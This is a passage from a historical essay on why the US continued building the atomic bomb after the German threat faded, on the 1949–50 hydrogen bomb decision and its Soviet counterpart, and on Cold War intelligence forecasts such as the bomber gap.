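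Most of the scientists knew nothing of these discussions. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani in 1995 that he was amazed by the 1943 minutes, because he had believed Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Glenn Seaborg, who led the team that first isolated plutonium, remembered it the same way. Groves had divided the project into compartments so that people knew only what they needed for their own work, which kept them from discussing what the bomb was for.

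According to Houghton, American intelligence made no considerable effort to find out about Japanese atomic work. Officials thought Japan lacked the raw materials, the industry and enough qualified scientists, and they had seen no sign that it was interested. A bomb for use on Japan therefore needed a different justification from the fear of a rival bomb that had brought many of the scientists to the project.

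In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, he and Churchill agreed in writing that when a bomb was ready it might, "after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". They did not mention using it on Germany, which by then had little of a bomb project left to deter. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that same month, Bush dismissed the idea of threatening Germany with the bomb as futile. He told Roosevelt that it would be a mistake to make a threat the United States could not carry out, and Roosevelt agreed to postpone the matter.

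But Germany was not entirely out of consideration. On 30 December 1944, with the Allied advance stalled, Roosevelt raised the possibility of using the bomb there. Groves left three versions of the conversation. In Groves's memoir, Roosevelt wants the bomb ready for Germany if the European war is still going on. In an interview from about 1963, quoted by Wellerstein, Groves tells him that it would be very difficult because there are no B-29s in Europe and the Germans would do anything to shoot down a new type of plane. In TIME's *The Bomb That Didn’t Drop*, Groves promises, "We can and will do it."

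The versions differ most over how willing Groves was. Wellerstein suspects that Groves worked out some of his objections later and at the time did not expect a bomb before Germany fell. Roosevelt raises the subject in all three versions, and his question shows how far the project's purpose had moved. A month after Goudsmit had found no German bomb, the president was asking about using the weapon to break a stalemate.

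Groves claimed after the war that this had been the purpose from the start. Groves (1945), in *General Leslie Groves’ Statement to the Officers about the Atomic Bomb*, recalled telling the president of DuPont in 1942 that the first country to develop the weapon could end the war quickly. The remark combines two reasons for building the bomb that later stopped applying together. If the first country to get the bomb would win, the United States had to worry about Germany getting it first, but it also had a reason to build the bomb even if Germany was not trying.

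### "The race element"

Groves and Patterson separated the two reasons on 27 March 1945. According to Groves's record, Patterson asked whether anyone showed signs of "flinching from the use" of the bomb. Groves said he had heard no such rumours, and that flinching would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised, urged or even permitted the work. They agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture", but not "the necessity for going ahead".

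The passage that Byers quotes does not explain why the work was still necessary. The obvious reason is the war with Japan. Another possible reason is concern for reputations, which Groves mentioned and which fits the fear of blame that officials had already expressed to one another. We also know of Patterson's agreement only from Groves. Even so, the passage is unusually direct evidence that two senior officials considered what would happen to the case for the bomb once Germany was no longer a rival, and that neither thought the work should stop.

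Groves told the story differently in his memoir. In the passage excerpted by Isegoria, he wrote that after V-E Day (Victory in Europe, 8 May), Patterson raised the effect of Germany's defeat. The two men may have discussed it twice, but if there was only one conversation, the 1945 record is a better guide to its date than a book Groves published seventeen years later.

The six-week difference in dates matters because the March record shows that officials had settled the question before Germany surrendered. A May date would make it look like a response to the surrender. The record also gives some support to the insurance case. The two men said that Germany's defeat "would remove" the race, so they still counted the race as one of their reasons four months after Goudsmit's finding.

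### Rotblat and the scientists who stayed

Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He had asked to leave when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Los Alamos security officers had a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He discredited the charges by showing that the file's dates were wrong, but the officers forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

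Rotblat later described the reasons other scientists gave for staying. Most often, they were curious whether the calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed a bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, so they put off their objections until peace came. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were "quite content to leave it to others to decide" how to use their work.

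His list may be too harsh on the majority, since he could not discuss his decision with them at the time. But it agrees with what Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, said about himself. Byers reports that Feynman told the BBC, shortly before his death, that in the race against time he had forgotten to think about why he joined. He had kept working urgently out of habit after the fear of Germany was gone, and did not claim to have weighed the war with Japan and decided to stay.

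Historians have raised doubts about Rotblat's own account of why he left. Andrew Brown, his biographer, argues that the British partly pushed him out. French scientists on the project wanted to return to newly liberated Paris and see their old leader Joliot, a known Communist. This alarmed Groves and caused a row between the British and American governments. James Chadwick, who led the British team, therefore had reason to remove members who were not British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. Wellerstein notes that Rotblat himself warned that he had left out "extraneous personal elements" that might still have been important.

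Norris, responding to Wellerstein, asked why Rotblat stayed for another eight months if Groves's dinner-table remark about the Soviets had shocked him in March 1944. Rotblat had given an answer in 1998, when he told the National Security Archive that he soon doubted Germany could make a bomb but was not sure it wouldn't find a shortcut. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who exchanged e-mails with Rotblat, wrote in The New York Review of Books that the remark shocked Rotblat but the news about Germany made him leave.

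The sources disagree about when that news came. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, which the historian Martin Sherwin recorded in 1989, Rotblat was sure that Chadwick told him in October 1944. This would have been before the Alsos team reached Strasbourg, which surprised Sherwin. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat* puts it in November. October is plausible, because the British had reached their conclusion almost a year earlier and Chadwick had access to intelligence. But Rotblat was not always reliable about months. He told Sherwin that he arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, but Groves's appointment book lists him visiting Groves's Washington office on 25 February, before he went to Los Alamos.

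Rotblat was not consistent about Groves's words either. In his published account, Groves said the "real purpose" of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In OSTI's account, Groves called this "the whole purpose", but in the interview with Sherwin, Rotblat remembered him describing it as one purpose among others. That version is much less dramatic, and a general fighting two wars could easily have said it. It would also fit Groves's orders to end the war as soon as possible.

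Despite these problems, Rotblat consistently gave the news about Germany as his reason for leaving. Chadwick may have welcomed his departure without having caused it. But not everyone who stayed in December 1944 had chosen to continue despite that news. Groves tried to limit the spread of the Alsos findings, according to Norris, and men as senior as Bethe and Seaborg still expected to use the bomb on Germany. Most of the scientists first seriously considered whether to continue after the German surrender in May 1945, when the test was only ten weeks away. Some in Chicago then argued in the Franck Report against using the bomb on Japan without warning, but the laboratories kept working.

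### How the three views fit the record

The insurance case explains the first years well. Officials who cared only about having the weapon would have had little reason to warn one another in secret about German "punishing blows", or to send the Alsos mission behind the Allied armies to find out whether the danger was real. Alsos is imperfect evidence, because seizing scientists and uranium was worthwhile for other reasons too. Officials who sincerely wanted the bomb as insurance could also have kept going through 1944, when doubt remained about the German program and much of the money had already been spent.

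The argument that an adversary would build the bomb first does not explain well why the work continued in 1945. Groves and Patterson discussed the end of the race and still agreed to go ahead. A defender can say that the bomb had become a way to save lives in the war with Japan. That may well have been a good reason to continue, but it was a different one, since Japan was not about to build a bomb first.

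The view that fear creates the race explains why Americans became so frightened of a German programme that barely existed. It does not explain the behaviour of Germany, which never responded to the American effort, partly because the Americans kept it secret. According to Norris, Groves used captured German agents in 1944 to tell Berlin that a few people at American universities were doing minor work on atomic energy. He reasoned that the Germans would find a small effort more believable than none.

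This secrecy makes it impossible to say what Germany would have done if it had known. Convincing proof of the Manhattan Project in 1942 might have frightened Speer into a crash programme, or it might have confirmed that the task was too big for a country under bombardment. The theory also does not easily explain why the work continued in the last months of the war, when the fear of Germany had gone. Fear of the Soviet Union could explain this, but there is little evidence that a Soviet bomb was the main reason officials gave one another for finishing their own.

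If the German threat served to justify other aims, we would expect the work to continue after good news about the German bomb, and it did. This explanation also fits the early talk of bombing Truk, the lack of plans for bombing Germany, and the change in the project's stated purpose while the work continued as before. It explains the early years less well, because the fear of Germany in 1942 and 1943 was real.

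So the three views fit different people and different years. Until about the end of 1943, insurance best explains why senior officials wanted the bomb. From early 1944 they relied increasingly on a second reason, victory over Japan, and by March 1945 it was enough without the first. Nobody had to make a dramatic decision to continue, because the second reason had been available all along. The change most affected scientists such as Rotblat, for whom Germany was the only reason.

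A record of Roosevelt, Stimson, Bush or Groves considering whether to slow or stop the project in the weeks after Goudsmit's finding could confirm or overturn this account. The insurance case for that winter would be much stronger if they had continued because they still feared a German bomb, and much weaker if they had accepted the finding and never discussed stopping. Neither Wellerstein nor Makhijani cites such a record. The closest thing is the meeting of 30 December 1944, when Groves and Stimson met the president about a month after the news from Strasbourg. In the accounts of it that Wellerstein and TIME quote, Roosevelt asks whether he can drop the bomb on Germany, but there is no discussion of whether he still needs it.

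## Whether the Soviet Union would have built the weapons anyway

After 1945 the Soviet Union replaced Germany as the rival and, unlike Germany, it built the bomb. Anyone who wanted the United States to hold back therefore had to explain how Moscow would respond.

### The Soviet atomic project

David Holloway, a historian at Stanford University, reconstructed the Soviet side in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). In 1940 two young physicists in Leningrad, Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, found that uranium occasionally splits without being struck by a neutron. The German invasion of June 1941 interrupted most Soviet work on fission. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, went to a university library in Voronezh to see whether foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on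 fission, as Szilard had wanted them to do to keep Germany ignorant. Flerov concluded that they were working in secret, and that spring he wrote to Stalin to ask for a Soviet project.

By then an agent in London had also passed on the conclusions of the MAUD Committee. The Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942, and in early 1943 it chose the physicist Igor Kurchatov to lead a new laboratory. Soviet leaders started the project because of Western work, but they were not yet racing, and the laboratory still had fewer than a hundred staff in spring 1944. Holloway argues that Stalin and the men around him did not grasp the bomb's political importance until Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin put Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of a crash programme.

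Espionage sped up the Soviet programme. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a physicist who joined the department that handled atomic intelligence after the war found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them American. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes the first Soviet bomb as a "Sovietized" copy of the Nagasaki weapon. But the spies could not supply uranium, which was very scarce until Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of it in occupied Germany. Kurchatov thought this find saved about a year. Holloway estimates that without intelligence, the Soviet Union could have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952 instead of 1949.

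The American and British work therefore gave Soviet physicists a reason to start, a design to copy and, at Hiroshima, proof that a bomb would work. It also gave Stalin a reason to hurry. But he might still have built a bomb if nobody else had. Soviet physicists understood chain reactions before any spy reported on them, and Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Roosevelt or Truman had told him frankly about theirs.

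In the illustrative figures for the insurance case, a third country's bomb does 500 units of harm, and building in 1942 stops being worthwhile if it makes such a bomb 16 percentage points more likely. If there was already a nine in ten chance that the Soviet Union would build one some day, American building could add at most 10 points, or 50 units of harm, and the project would still come out 30 units ahead. But the American project probably had its largest effect on when the Soviet bomb arrived, which this calculation leaves out. The Soviet Union, ruined by the war, would have been very unlikely to test a bomb by 1949 if it had needed to find out for itself whether one was possible.

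American officials did try to prevent the competition. In September 1945, *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* supported Stimson's plan to approach Moscow and suggested that the United States might offer to stop making bombs and put the existing ones out of use if Britain and Russia accepted similar limits. The following March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. The United States would share its knowledge in stages and could keep making bombs in the meantime. Bernard Baruch's version, presented that June, added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk, and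 the talks failed.

### The committee's answer

Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949, years before most American forecasters had expected one. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his fellow commissioners to make an intensive effort on the hydrogen bomb, or "super". McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, quotes Strauss calling this "the way to stay ahead" in a 1982 account of the debate in The New York Review of Books. The physicists Ernest Lawrence, Luis Alvarez and Edward Teller agreed with Strauss, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy.

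The commission consulted its scientific advisers, who met on 29 and 30 October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted to study how to produce more uranium and plutonium, make more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and work on the "booster", a fission bomb made more efficient by a little fusion fuel. But none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority effort on the super. They warned that only exploding one would show whether a design worked. They also objected that such a bomb could not be confined to military targets, so using it would take the policy of "exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

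Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed an annex saying that a super should never be produced. They thought it by no means certain that the Russians would make one within ten years. They answered the argument that the Russians might succeed by saying that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them", and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective" in reprisal if the Soviet Union used a super. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example and limit the scale of future wars.

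The other two members, Fermi and Rabi, called the super "an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the United States to pair its renunciation with an invitation to other nations to make the same pledge. They thought the United States could very probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge. Like the majority, they considered the existing atomic bombs adequate for retaliation.

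Both annexes therefore granted that the Soviet Union might go ahead. Only the majority's hope of setting an example depended on Soviet goodwill, and Bundy notes that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for that hope. The committee mainly disputed the third and fourth premises of the rival argument. It denied that a Soviet super would leave the United States much worse off, given its atomic bombs, or that an American super would prevent a Soviet one.

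The commission split three to two against going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. According to its report to the president, *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (Lilienthal, 1949), the Russians could probably develop the bomb about as quickly as the Americans. The report expressed doubt that hydrogen bombs would greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956, compared with making more fission bombs. It also predicted that the two programmes would "intensify in a new way the arms race". Henry Smyth, a physicist on the commission, wanted to announce that the United States would not go ahead and to reopen talks. He thought a refusal would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

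### The case for going ahead

McMahon thought the committee had contradicted itself. In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, he asked why anyone should single out the super for objection if it could do no more than the bombs the country already had. If it was a new order of weapon, as he believed, its military role would be decisive. He calculated that it would take about 23 atomic bombs to match a super that destroyed 150 square miles, and about 143 to match one that destroyed 1,000. An attacker could use a few supers on cities and save its atomic bombs for the enemy's air bases, which would weaken the retaliation.

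This was a serious objection in 1949, but it lost force as the American stockpile grew. *What If Truman Hadn’t Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein, 2012) puts the 1955 stockpiles at 3,057 fission weapons for the United States and 200 for the Soviet Union. By McMahon's ratio of fission bombs to supers, the American stock could devastate as much ground as about 130 of the smaller supers. Few Soviet targets were also big enough to need a super. McMahon gave the areas of Moscow and Leningrad as about 120 and 110 square miles, and mentioned the argument that only two or three Soviet cities were large enough. American cities were larger and more exposed, including to a bomb brought into harbour by ship. McMahon took this as a reason to get the super first, but it was an equally good reason to want nobody to have one.

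Strauss (1949) put the case more briefly in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* of 25 November. He thought that a Russian project might already be well along and that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. If the United States renounced it alone, the Soviet Union could very easily end up as the only country with it. He doubted that the Kremlin would believe an American renunciation. He also saw a danger that Smyth had missed. If the United States renounced the weapon and later changed its mind during a crisis, the Soviet Union might take this as a sign of hostile intent.

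The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that a Soviet super without an American one would be "intolerable", and that an American decision not to develop the weapon "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". These statements could both be true, but they did not settle the matter, because the committee had accepted the second and disputed the first. The Chiefs did not explain why atomic bombs would fail to deter a country with supers. They also listed advantages that had nothing to do with a Soviet super, such as more flexible war plans and better use of scarce ore.

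Teller's argument depended on how easily the Russians could find a working design. Gorelik (2020), in *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, prints the secret assessments that Teller and Hans Bethe wrote in 1952, after Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found the design that worked. Bethe considered the discovery "largely accidental" and very different from anything that Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist who spied for Moscow, could have learned at Los Alamos before he left in 1946. He warned that if the Americans publicly intensified their efforts, "we shall force the Russians even more into developing this weapon". Teller called the new design "a relatively slight modification" of ideas known at Los Alamos in 1946, and thought the Russians might be far ahead. Soviet physicists found a similar design in 1954, about three years after Teller. That timing fits Teller's view of the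 difficulty better than Bethe's, although Teller was wrong to suspect that the Russians were ahead.

### Truman's seven minutes

Truman asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Lilienthal to advise him. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why Stalin would follow an American example. By 19 January 1950 Truman had already decided that the Chiefs' position "made good sense". The three men brought him their recommendation on 31 January, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case "we have no choice".

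Truman asked only whether the weapon was feasible and whether the Russians could make it. The General Advisory Committee had conceded that they might succeed and had argued about what would follow, but Truman did not ask about that or read the supporting analysis.

Truman's public announcement was low-key. Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) says that he has told the commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there is a satisfactory plan for international control. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort. On 31 January he had also ordered a review of the country's objectives in peace and war, which became NSC 68. According to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the paper that recommended the review had warned that a programme to find out whether the bomb was feasible might prejudge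 more fundamental decisions, but Truman began the programme before he considered the strategy.

Fuchs confessed to spying four days before the meeting, too late to affect the decision. His confession became public a few days after the meeting and made the decision look prudent, because newspapers reported that he might have given away work on the hydrogen bomb.

### How far behind could the United States have fallen?

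Strauss later claimed that Truman had acted just in time. If the Americans had waited for a Soviet test, he wrote, there was no reason to think that they would have had time to catch up. Herbert York tested this claim in his Scientific American article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) and in his book *The Advisors* the next year. He used the dates of the actual tests to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had ignored his restraint.

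The United States exploded Mike, the first device of the Teller–Ulam type, on 1 November 1952. It had the force of about ten million tons of TNT, but at some 80 tons it was too heavy for any aircraft to carry as a weapon. The Soviet test of 12 August 1953, which the Americans called Joe 4, had a force of 400,000 tons. It was a single bomb with layers of uranium and fusion fuel, and about four-fifths of its energy came from fission. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb comparable to the Teller–Ulam design on 22 November 1955.

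York assumed that if the United States had held back from building a hydrogen bomb, it would still have improved its fission bombs, as the committee wanted. In November 1952 it tested King, a fission bomb with a yield equal to 500,000 tons of TNT, and York thought this test might have come sooner without the work on Mike. Joe 4 would therefore have been no more powerful than the bombs the Americans could already make. But the Americans would have detected that it used fusion and started a crash programme at once.

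The American programme took about 32 months from Truman's order of March 1950 to the Mike test. If it had started in August 1953 and taken as long, it would have finished in April 1956. York thought the Americans would probably have been quicker starting in 1953, because by then they had much better computers and results from a 1951 booster test. He estimated that they would have had their first true hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

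In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still tests its own two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. In his most probable case, the test comes only in 1957 or 1958, because without the American Mike test to show them that a better design existed, Soviet scientists would have had less reason to look for one. The last row of the table is harsher than York's cases, since it assumes that the Americans ignore Joe 4 and start only after the Soviet test of November 1955.

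| | First American hydrogen bomb | First comparable Soviet bomb | American position |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years ahead |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | 9 months to 3 years ahead |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | 2 months ahead to 5 months behind |
| No American response to Joe 4 | July 1958 | November 1955 | 32 months behind |

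A gap of five months between first tests would have mattered little. Officials feared that the Russians would be first to have something like 100 readily deliverable hydrogen bombs, according to a later Defense Department memorandum published by the Office of the Historian. York pointed out that a country usually needs several years to go from a prototype to a large number of weapons, and American factories could produce more.

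The weakest part of the calculation is the 32 months. Wellerstein asks whether Teller and Ulam would have had their idea without the crash programme, and whether a programme begun in 1953 would have found it as quickly. If Bethe was right that luck played a large part, the later programme might have taken much longer. But Soviet physicists made the same discovery soon after they gave up on their own version of the design that had misled the Americans, so it probably didn't require extraordinary luck.

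Soviet sources that York did not have also make his most probable case look too hopeful. Wellerstein and Geist show that Soviet designers saw the layered bomb as a step towards much bigger weapons, and suspect that it led them to their version of the Teller–Ulam idea. The designers always meant to reach a megaton with it. By August 1955 they had a version with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons ready to test, but they dropped it because the newer design needed about a quarter as much nuclear material. In a world without Mike, they might have tested that bomb and had a megaton weapon one to eight months before the Americans. It would have been expensive, and they could not have made it much more powerful. Even so, American restraint would probably have led to something closer to a tie than to the comfortable lead York expected.

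If both countries had developed the hydrogen bomb at the same time, the Americans would still have had about fifteen times as many fission weapons, many within range of Soviet cities. Bundy accepted York's technical case but rejected his political one. He argued that no president could have renounced the bomb, then watched the Soviet Union test something like it, without terrible political damage at home. Bundy's argument explains well why Truman acted, but it concerns the danger to a president rather than to the country.

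### Sakharov's testimony

Andrei Sakharov designed the layered bomb and helped to invent its successor before he became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident. He had no reason to flatter Stalin and had opposed Teller on other questions, yet in 1989 he judged that there were very strong arguments for the position Teller had taken forty years earlier. He thought that Stalin and Beria already knew what the weapon could do and would not have given it up even if the United States had halted its own work, temporarily or permanently. They would have taken a halt as a deceptive manoeuvre or as a sign of "stupidity or weakness".

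The dates support him. Yakov Zeldovich's group had been working since 1946 on a design based on early American ideas. In the spring of 1948 a detailed report from Fuchs reached Moscow, and in June the government expanded the effort and drafted Sakharov, then a young physicist, to help with the calculations. Within about two months he had thought of the layered design. By the time Oppenheimer's committee met in October 1949, the Soviet Union had been working on two designs for a year, so Truman could not have prevented the start of a Soviet programme by holding back in 1950. York and Bundy had assumed that the two governments decided at about the same time.

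But the Soviet effort was also a reaction to an American one. Zeldovich began with American ideas, and Stalin sped up the work because of Fuchs's report on American research. The report showed only that the Americans were interested in the hydrogen bomb, but that was enough to frighten Soviet leaders. In 1948 the United States had no crash programme to build one, and its leading design did not work. So the argument that an adversary would build it first persuaded Soviet leaders too, though they had weaker evidence about the United States than Truman had about the Soviet Union.

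Sakharov's testimony has limits. He was a junior scientist in 1949 and took no part in Stalin's decisions. Gorelik, who sides with Teller, notes that Sakharov never saw some of the most important Soviet documents. Sakharov was also describing Stalin and Beria, and Stalin died in March 1953, before the Soviet Union tested any thermonuclear weapon. York thought American restraint might have delayed the largest bombs until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, both of whom took arms control more seriously. He thought the chance of this was much less than even but worth a small risk.

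Sakharov and York do not contradict each other. Both of York's alternative histories assume that the Soviet Union ignores American restraint, as Sakharov thought it would have. York argued that the United States would have been safe anyway. Sakharov's evidence refutes the majority's hope that Moscow would follow America's example, but it does little to weaken their claim that atomic bombs were enough.

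Others who took part still disagree with York about safety. Kenneth Ford, a physicist who joined the American project in 1950, wrote in the National Security Archive's *Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department* that the world has been safer because the United States was first. He may be right that an American lead was better than a Soviet one, but it is less clear that a three-year American lead was better than a tie a few years later.

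### The test ban that nobody proposed

Bundy thought Truman made the right choice between the options his advisers gave him, but that they framed the issue badly. They had him choose between building the hydrogen bomb and renouncing it, when he could instead have offered Stalin a ban on thermonuclear tests. The ban would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, because aircraft and instruments outside the country had already detected the Soviet atomic test of 1949. And because nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb would work without exploding one, a ban on tests would have come close to a ban on the weapon.

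Bundy believed this was only a short step from what Fermi and Rabi had suggested, but nobody took it, partly because Truman insisted on deciding in secret before the public could debate the matter. George Kennan, the State Department's head of planning, did not even know how many atomic bombs the country had. Bundy also blamed the hostility between the two camps. On 21 October Oppenheimer thought research on the super was unavoidable, but ten days later he opposed any development.

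Bundy went too far in writing that nobody presented different choices to the president. In its report of 9 November, the commission told Truman that two scientists would give up the super only if the Soviet Union did the same, and that two commissioners, Gordon Dean and Strauss himself, wanted to approach Moscow through secret channels first and build the bomb only if that failed. Strauss did not mention this step in his letter sixteen days later. McMahon attacked the idea of "a mere paper pledge" and told Truman that distant instruments would not detect the products of a fusion explosion. So Truman had the outline of an agreement, but nobody with influence worked it out in detail or argued for it.

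McMahon turned out to be wrong about detection. After Joe 4, a panel led by Bethe analysed the fallout and found that the bomb had used enriched uranium and involved a substantial thermonuclear reaction. The panel could also estimate how much energy had come from fusion. The United States would therefore have noticed a Soviet violation of that size.

The United States would also have given up very little at first by making the offer. In January 1950 nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. Teller and Ulam found their design in March 1951, and the first American test involving a thermonuclear reaction took place that May. A ban would therefore have stopped no American test for more than fifteen months, and theoretical work could have continued. If Stalin had refused, Truman could have gone ahead with little or no delay and with a better case to put to other countries. If Stalin had accepted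 to gain time, as Sakharov's account suggests he might have, he still could not have tested a bomb without being detected.

Restraint would have required the United States to give up more by the autumn of 1952, when it had a device ready. A State Department panel led by Oppenheimer wanted to postpone the Mike test so that the government could try for a ban first, an idea Vannevar Bush had pressed on Acheson earlier that year. The historian Barton Bernstein asked in a 1989 article, *Crossing the Rubicon*, whether this was another missed opportunity. Delay would have meant giving up part of a real lead for an uncertain negotiation, during the Korean War and just before a presidential election. Acheson would not try to stop a programme with so much momentum, and Truman let the test go ahead.

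On Sakharov's evidence, Stalin would probably have refused a ban or tried to cheat, and Bundy did not claim that he would have accepted one. The argument for offering a ban anyway is that even a small chance of success justified trying, because trying had almost no downside. The officials who justified building the bomb as insurance used the same reasoning, but they did not apply it to offering a ban.

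### What the spending figures can show

One decision can always be an exception, so political scientists have also looked for action and reaction in forty years of American and Soviet military budgets. Most started from a model that Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, developed in the 1930s. If x is one country's level of arms and y is its rival's, then

change in x = k × y − a × x + g

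Here k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's weapons, a measures how much cost restrains its buildup, and g stands for the grievances and ambitions that would make it arm even if the rival had no weapons. The rival has an equation of the same form.

The model separates the two possibilities. Suppose that for both countries a is 1, k is 0.5 and g is 100. Each settles at a level of 200. If one disarms completely, the other drops to 100, so half of its arms were a reaction and it would have built the other half anyway. Sakharov in effect thought that for Stalin's hydrogen bomb g was large and k was close to zero. People who think fear drives the race believe k is large. With k at 0.9, each country would settle at 1,000, and nine-tenths of that would be reaction. If k is larger than a for both countries, their arms grow without limit.

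Estimates of how strongly each superpower's military spending responded to the other's varied with the years, the data and the form of the equation. Each country's budget closely followed its own budget of the year before, and adding the rival's spending often improved the predictions very little. In 1981 Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward studied American, Soviet and Chinese military spending and found more support for domestic explanations than for Richardson's theory that rivals arm in response to each other. John Williams and Michael McGinnis argued in 1988 that the superpowers did react, but by anticipating each other's spending instead of responding to the previous year's figures.

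Anticipation is a serious problem for these tests. If American officials expect Soviet spending to rise next year and raise their own budget now, the American increase comes first, and the result of a statistical test may wrongly suggest that it caused the Soviet one. Two budgets can also rise together because both economies are growing. The Soviet figures were American estimates, and in 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence. In his 1982 article *Let the Researcher Beware*, the political scientist Richard Stoll warned against relying on Richardson's equations to measure an arms race.

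Even with perfect budget figures, historians could learn little about what drove the hydrogen bomb programmes. McMahon put the cost of developing the bomb at $200–300 million over several years, when the United States was spending about $13 billion a year on defence. Stalin sped up his programme in 1948 because of a spy's report on American research, which had cost very little, and Truman ordered the American programme to counter a Soviet hydrogen bomb that did not yet exist.

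## How accurate the estimates of the rival were

The United States built much of its arsenal to counter weapons that officials expected a rival to have in a few years, so the size of the arsenal depended on their forecasts. Officials had greatly overestimated Germany, but their first important forecast about the Soviet Union was an underestimate.

### The bomb that came early

In October 1946 American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that further study made the analysts more confident but less accurate. By July 1948 they thought that mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

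The analysts had based their timeline on the Manhattan Project. In 1947 they believed that the Soviet Union had at best a small trial reactor, the stage Fermi had reached in December 1942, and they assumed it would progress from there at the American pace. They did not account for what Soviet scientists had gained from spies, from captured German specialists and from knowing that a bomb would work.

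The analysts also relied too much on geology. The Americans had ore containing 50 per cent uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent, and pre-war surveys suggested that it was scarce. Then a source inside a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Chemists use such calcium to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody could think of another use for so much. Each monthly shipment was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium, but the analysts trusted the surveys and concluded that there was not enough ore for a programme of that size.

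A worst-case estimate from June 1947 held that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before January 1950, even if it matched the American pace. The Soviet test came four months before this "absolute lower limit". The worst case rested on the same American timetable and the same doubts about the Soviet supply of uranium ore as the main estimate, so it did not allow for the possibility that those assumptions were wrong.

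Monitoring for foreign nuclear tests was a cheaper precaution and worked better, because it was useful whether or not the forecasts were right. According to the National Security Archive, Lewis Strauss and other officials wanted to detect such tests to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor", and a provisional monitoring network was running routinely by the spring of 1949.

### The bomber gap

In 1955 US intelligence agencies began to forecast that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers able to reach the United States by about 1960. It never had more than 150, plus about 50 used to refuel other aircraft. These figures come from *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a review of the whole Cold War record by Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst. The CIA had accepted the projections from the Air Force. It then studied photographs of Soviet aircraft factories taken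 by the U-2 spy plane, and by 1958 the supposed bomber gap had disappeared.

The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes the error to mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary wants what we would want in its place. The Americans relied on intercontinental bombers, so they expected the Soviet Union to build a large fleet of them too, even though it had little experience of long-range bombing. Soviet planners were more worried about enemies nearby, including American aircraft based in Europe.

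Garthoff's figures for medium bombers, which could reach Europe but not easily America, support this explanation. The agencies expected about 700 by 1958, and by 1960 the Soviet Union had more than twice as many. The forecasts for medium and long-range bombers together come to about 1,450, against an actual force of a little over 1,500, so the analysts had the total nearly right but badly misjudged where the Soviet Union meant to send the bombers.

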